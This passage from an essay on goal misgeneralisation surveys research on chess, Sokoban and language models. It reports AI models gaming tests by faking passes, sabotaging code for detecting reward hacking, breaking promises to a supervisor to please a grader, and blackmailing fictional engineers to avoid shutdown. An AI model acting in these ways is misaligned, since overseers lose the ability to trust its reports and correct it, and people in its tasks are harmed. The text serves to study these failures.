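The chess network has an output that estimates the chance of winning, which looks like a represented objective. But in 97 per cent of the puzzles where the network discarded the right move, it played a move that led to a position this output rated lower than the one after the right move. The maze network comes closest to a goal swap, but moving an activation in it is more like changing the cheese's location than changing what the mouse seeks.

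### What is left of "it is only rules of thumb"

The Sokoban results make it unsafe to assume that a trained network doesn't search just because nobody built search into it. The conditions did favour search, because the levels varied a great deal, mistakes were irreversible, and the network could run the same layers repeatedly. Even Ivan Vendrov had expected search in tasks with few regularities. But Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without that repeated processing, so its absence doesn't rule out search either.

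The description "only rules of thumb" may also fit a network's parts but mislead about the network as a whole. Each filter in the Sokoban network follows a simple local rule, such as "if a box will move right from here, it will probably move right from the next square too". Together, these rules find routes through levels that the network has never seen. The chess network's behaviour is consistent with habits and fragments of calculation competing to determine the move, as they might in a grandmaster with one second to play. For such systems, it is more useful to ask how far ahead they look, in which situations, and what can override the result than to ask whether they search or follow rules of thumb.

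A network's failure in a new situation may also be easy to reverse. Small adjustments recovered most of the chess network's discarded solutions and let the Sokoban network solve a larger level. A network that fails a test may therefore have the skill but be unable to use it, and a little more training might fix that.

The argument about deception is stronger. These networks look ahead over pushes and captures, and none of the studies found a representation of the training process or of what trainers might change. A network can therefore plan within its task without being able to plan against its developers. But developers who want to rely on this for a particular system would have to show what its plans can be about. That could be difficult, since six years after Guez and colleagues described the Sokoban design, researchers had only partly explained a network with 96 channels.

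## Do large language models pursue misgeneralised goals?

The chess, Sokoban and maze networks each learned a single game, but a large language model goes through several kinds of training. It first learns to predict large amounts of text, then to imitate example conversations. After that, it receives rewards from human raters or models trained to judge as they do, and from programs that automatically grade tasks such as coding. If the finished model misbehaves, any of these stages may be the cause. The rewards are also often flawed, so InstructGPT's advice on stealing could reflect either a misgeneralised goal or a faulty reward.

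Researchers have to infer a model's goal from what it writes and does. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Good behaviour in a test may therefore show only that the model recognised that it was being tested.

The misbehaviour that researchers have found has three main explanations. The model may have a steady goal, which should survive a change of name, role or task, and should produce new behaviour when the model learns of a new way to achieve it. It may have slipped into a persona, one of the many characters it learned to imitate from text, which should come and go with cues in the text. Or it may have a narrow habit, which should appear only in situations like those of its training. Goals and personas can overlap, though.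 *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, for example, uses "motivations" mostly for the high-level features that a model uses to simulate personas.

### When a rewarded cheat spreads

If a coding reward depends only on whether the tests pass, a model can earn it by editing the tests. This is reward hacking, a case of reward misspecification. The model has also misgeneralised if it goes on to misbehave in ways that earned no reward, such as sabotaging safety research. Bad behaviour that spreads from a rewarded cheat therefore involves both misspecification and misgeneralisation.

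The best-known example of such spread involves no reward. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer containing an undisclosed security hole. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, about 20 per cent of its answers were harmful or hostile to people, including the opinion that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. When the team changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class, the model learned to write the same code without becoming hostile.

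The security-class version suggests that the model learned a persona, that of an assistant who would slip a security hole into a stranger's program. A narrow habit of writing bad code cannot explain opinions about enslaving humans. A steady goal is not a good explanation either, since most of the answers were harmless, and Graham and colleagues found that a similar model contradicted itself far more than ordinary ones. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found more direct evidence for a persona in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). One feature of the network's activity, which was also strong in text about morally dubious characters, largely controlled the misalignment. Increasing it made a normal model misbehave, and a few hundred harmless training examples were enough to restore good behaviour in a misaligned one.

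A steady goal would become more plausible if such a model kept working towards the same harmful result throughout a long task, found ways round obstacles, and did so under different names and roles. Short answers to questions cannot show this behaviour.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied a more realistic case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments that Anthropic had used and that they knew to be exploitable. The model learned to cheat, for example by ending a program early with a signal that all tests had passed. At about the same point in training, it began doing worse on alignment evaluations it had not been trained on. When the team asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the code in 12 per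 cent of attempts.

They largely prevented the spread by saying in the training instructions that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Cheating earned the same reward with or without this instruction, so the reward alone did not cause the spread. As with the security class, the difference seems to lie in what the behaviour implied about the model's character. This remedy, known as inoculation prompting, is only partial, and later work has found that it can still lead to undesirable generalisation.

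Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the cheating model behave well in chats, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. The model may have had different personas for the two settings, the safety training may have produced only a narrow habit, or the model may have had a steady goal that it hid where it expected trainers to look. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to change what the model believes about who is checking its work while keeping the task the same.

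### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model may also misbehave because it has learned to please whatever grades its work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, and define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. A model can earn high rewards without doing this, as the corner-seeker on the five-by-five grid does.

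Pleasing the grader is an unusually hard proxy goal to correct through training. The designers of CoinRun could separate the coin from the end of the level by moving the coin. But if a reward is correct, pleasing the grader and doing the intended task require the same behaviour in every training episode, so no new episode can separate them unless the model misjudges what the grader wants. If the reward is flawed, pleasing the grader scores higher than doing the task.

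Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing the model's beliefs. They fine-tuned models on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers that describe what the grader rewards. The documents do not show any AI acting on this information, since the model might then copy the behaviour. The team could not rely on stating the grader's preferences in the prompt, because models sometimes recognise this as a test. GPT-5.5, for example, noticed that the grader and users had different preferences and submitted code in the style users preferred.

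Early versions of the method failed because beliefs spread from one party to another. A model that read about the grader's love of a certain coding style might conclude that users wanted it too, and adopt the style for their sake. The team therefore set two parties against each other and trained two copies of each model. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, and users prefer ordinary loops. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

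gap = R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions)

where R is the share of programs that use comprehensions. A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 1, one that always follows users has a gap of −1, and one that ignores both has a gap of 0. The team usually converts each share to log odds before subtracting, because a share that starts near 0 or 1 has little room to move.

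They first tried the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, it identified the right party every time. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, as the unmodified model had already done. The documents may also make one party more believable than another. The method is therefore more reliable for comparing versions of a model than for identifying which party a single version tries to please.

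The main comparison uses four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one run of reinforcement learning for capability, with no safety training. The team made 36 fine-tuned copies of each version, covering three matters of coding style, and averaged the results over 14 sets of coding tasks. The later versions sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against an invented EU law. This increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the others. When the conflict did not involve the grader, the gaps changed comparatively little.

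A second experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish the task. The table gives the share of about 300 attempts in which it broke the promise:

| What the documents taught the model | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
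| The grader rewards honesty, and OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The gap rises from about 0.75 to 4.2 in log odds. The late version had already broken its promise about 87 per cent of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents made it honest when it believed honesty would earn the reward, rather than teaching it to lie. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, gave a similar pattern.

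In one attempt, the late version recalled from the documents that OpenAI's leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure. It considered admitting that it could not finish, predicted that this would fail the grader's tests, and decided to make the promise and break it. In its written reasoning, the model compared two options by the grade it expected for each. This comes close to the strict definition of an optimiser, even if nothing in the network's layers works this way. The researchers chose this example because it was striking, and they warn that a model's reasoning often does not map cleanly onto its actions.

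A narrow habit does not explain these results well, because the two copies of the late version did opposite things on the same task, depending on an invented fact about the grader. Reward hackers trained by another organisation, Redwood Research, are further evidence against it. They had learned to edit test files, which the documents never mention. Yet on one matter of coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points for a reward-hacking version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For another open model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15.

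It is harder to say whether the late version of o3 has a steady goal or adopts something like an exam candidate's persona when a task looks like an exercise that someone will mark. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a certain kind of task. Nearly all their tasks were short and involved code, where cues about grading are common. A steady goal would be the better explanation if the same model also followed the grader in long projects and ordinary conversations, where nothing resembles a marked exercise.

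Their method also cannot show why a model wants to please its grader. The model may value approval for its own sake or, as in deceptive alignment, seek it to protect another goal. Documents stating that the grader's verdicts no longer affect any training could help distinguish these motives, because only a model that was protecting another goal would then lose its reason to please the grader.

The o3 result comes from a single training run, and the one attempt to repeat it on another model did not find the effect. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues had needed many attempts to get reliable results themselves, and had warned that a null result on a new model might only mean that the documents had not worked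 well. The warning is reasonable, but it also makes the method hard to refute. For now, there is good evidence that one training run made a model more responsive to its grader, but little evidence of how common this is.

Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence from inside other models. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, the model represents environments that are easy to cheat in differently from those that are hard to cheat in, and this difference grew during training. When researchers pushed the model's activity away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. Its behaviour therefore depended on that representation, as the Sokoban network's behaviour depended on its planned routes. This doesn't establish that pleasing the grader was the model's final aim, because a model whose goal is to do a task properly also has reason to consider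 how its work will be checked.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Varied training helped the maze and video-game agents learn the intended goal, but in language models it may encourage reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework called trait selection decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that if computing power stays fixed, more varied training will favour strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

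An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, shows how this could happen. It sorts a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about the reward and those that rely on a "local" skill specific to the task. Training then changes three things:

1. The model reasons about reward more often if attempts of that kind earn more.
2. Each of the two skills improves with use, and both can eventually reach the same top score.
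3. Progress in one environment partly transfers to others, and transfers further if the environments are similar.

With a single environment, reward-seeking can prevail over the local skill either by starting out more successful or by improving so much faster that it catches up.

Adding training environments favours whichever skill transfers better between them. Suppose a developer can run 1,000 rounds of practice. If there is only one environment, a model can practise a trick that works only there in all 1,000 rounds. If the rounds are split evenly across 100 environments, it can practise a trick specific to one of them in only 10 rounds. In both cases, it can practise the general skill of working out what a grader checks in all 1,000 rounds. Hubinger and colleagues argued in the same way that varied tasks favour learned search.

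In the toy model, reward-seeking can therefore take over even if it starts out very rare, provided there are enough environments. The number needed roughly follows a power law in the starting probability, so if a tenfold drop in that probability required three times as many environments, a hundredfold drop would require about nine times as many. Simulations with environments that differed from each other gave the same general result, but only under the assumptions that reasoning about reward is an advantage on average and that it transfers at least as well as local skills do.

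The toy model's result depends mostly on those assumptions. The model also assumes that getting better at a task does nothing to improve the reward-seeking approach to it, which its own discussion calls "probably pretty unrealistic". One commenter noted that learning any skill takes effort. If a reward-seeker still needs the task-specific skill to write good code, reasoning about the grader may add little. Another suggested that drives tied to a particular context may be easier to learn, because they prompt the model to consider the most effective strategies.

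Reward-seeking is also not the only general strategy. Trying to do what the user intends works in every environment with a correct reward, so variety alone does not lead training to favour reward-seeking over the intended goal. Flawed rewards can, because the two strategies then earn different amounts. Training can also favour one strategy because it was already more common in the model's reasoning at the start. More varied training may therefore be harmless where the rewards are accurate but harmful where many of them can be cheated.

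Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly compares models that seek reward, or whatever else leads training to favour them, with schemers, which do so only to serve a long-term goal of their own. Training might favour either kind because each has a single goal that applies in all contexts. But a schemer must also keep checking whether good behaviour still serves its long-term goal. If it always does in training, the reasoning behind that check is never used and may gradually disappear, leaving an ordinary reward-seeker. This is an argument about what training would tend to produce, and nobody has yet observed it happening.

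Researchers could test the prediction about variety by training copies of one model with equal computing power on 10, 100 and 1,000 environments, then measuring how strongly each follows its grader. They would need to do this with both accurate and exploitable rewards. If reward-seeking increased with variety only when the rewards were exploitable, the cause would be misspecification. An increase under accurate rewards would be much better evidence of goal misgeneralisation.

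### Which alignment training carries over

The training that developers use to make models behave well can also fail to generalise. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, rather than training that had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of chats, so when the model acted as an agent with access to email, it fell back on what it had learned from its original training text. It treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as the AI in such a story would.

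This explanation implies that the model's behaviour should depend on which character it is playing, and in one test it did. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which we would not expect if the model had a steady goal of self-preservation.

The team then compared several kinds of training, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4. They used three fictional tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime:

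| Additional training | Average misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 3% |
| The same approach with nearly three times as much data | about 1% |

The examples in the second row showed the correct action in situations very like the tests, yet they barely helped. Explaining the reasons for the action helped much more. But training on scenarios that resembled the tests did not reduce misbehaviour when the team audited the models in a wider range of situations. The models seem to have learned to behave well only in a narrow range of situations, and because that range includes the tests, the tests can no longer reveal the problem.

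In another dataset, a user faces a moral dilemma and asks for advice, and the model gives a careful answer in line with Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. The model has no tools and takes no action itself. Even so, training on 3 million tokens of these conversations (a token is a word or part of one) reduced misbehaviour on the three tests about as much as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the tests. The model trained on the conversations also did best in the wider audit. When the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent.

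In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary chat training sped up improvement on the agent tests, even though the tools were not used. This fits MacDiarmid and colleagues' finding that safety training in chats did not carry over to work as an agent. OpenAI reports that alignment gains in its experiments also extended beyond the training domains and held up under adversarial pressure. Alignment training can evidently carry over widely, but good results in situations close to the training data are weak evidence that it has.

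Kutasov and colleagues interpret their results as a change of persona, in which the model learns what sort of character Claude is and behaves accordingly. The change is incomplete, since the model answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently. This difference persisted even in the later Claude Opus 4.5.

Reward-seeking is a less comfortable explanation. The constitution describes what Anthropic wants, so a model can also learn from documents about it what graders are likely to reward. A reward-seeker could behave better after reading them for the same reason that the late version of o3 kept its promises once it believed that honesty would be rewarded. The name effect and the influence of fictional stories fit the persona explanation better, but neither rules out reward-seeking.

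It is also unclear how long the gains last. In a controlled comparison, Kutasov and colleagues found that they survived further reinforcement learning, but in environments meant to make models less harmful. Long capability training is a harder test, since the o3 run became more responsive to its grader during such training. Anthropic also reports separate work in which AI agents designed alignment training, but says it did not test whether those gains would persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

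A stronger experiment would combine the two lines of research. Researchers would give a model the advice conversations, constitution documents and stories, train it for a long time on coding tasks with some exploitable rewards, and then teach copies of it opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards. If the model kept its promises even when it believed the grader rewarded breaking them, its honesty would no longer look like a way to earn reward. If it broke them as readily as the late version of o3, its good scores on the earlier tests would have been weak evidence about its goal.
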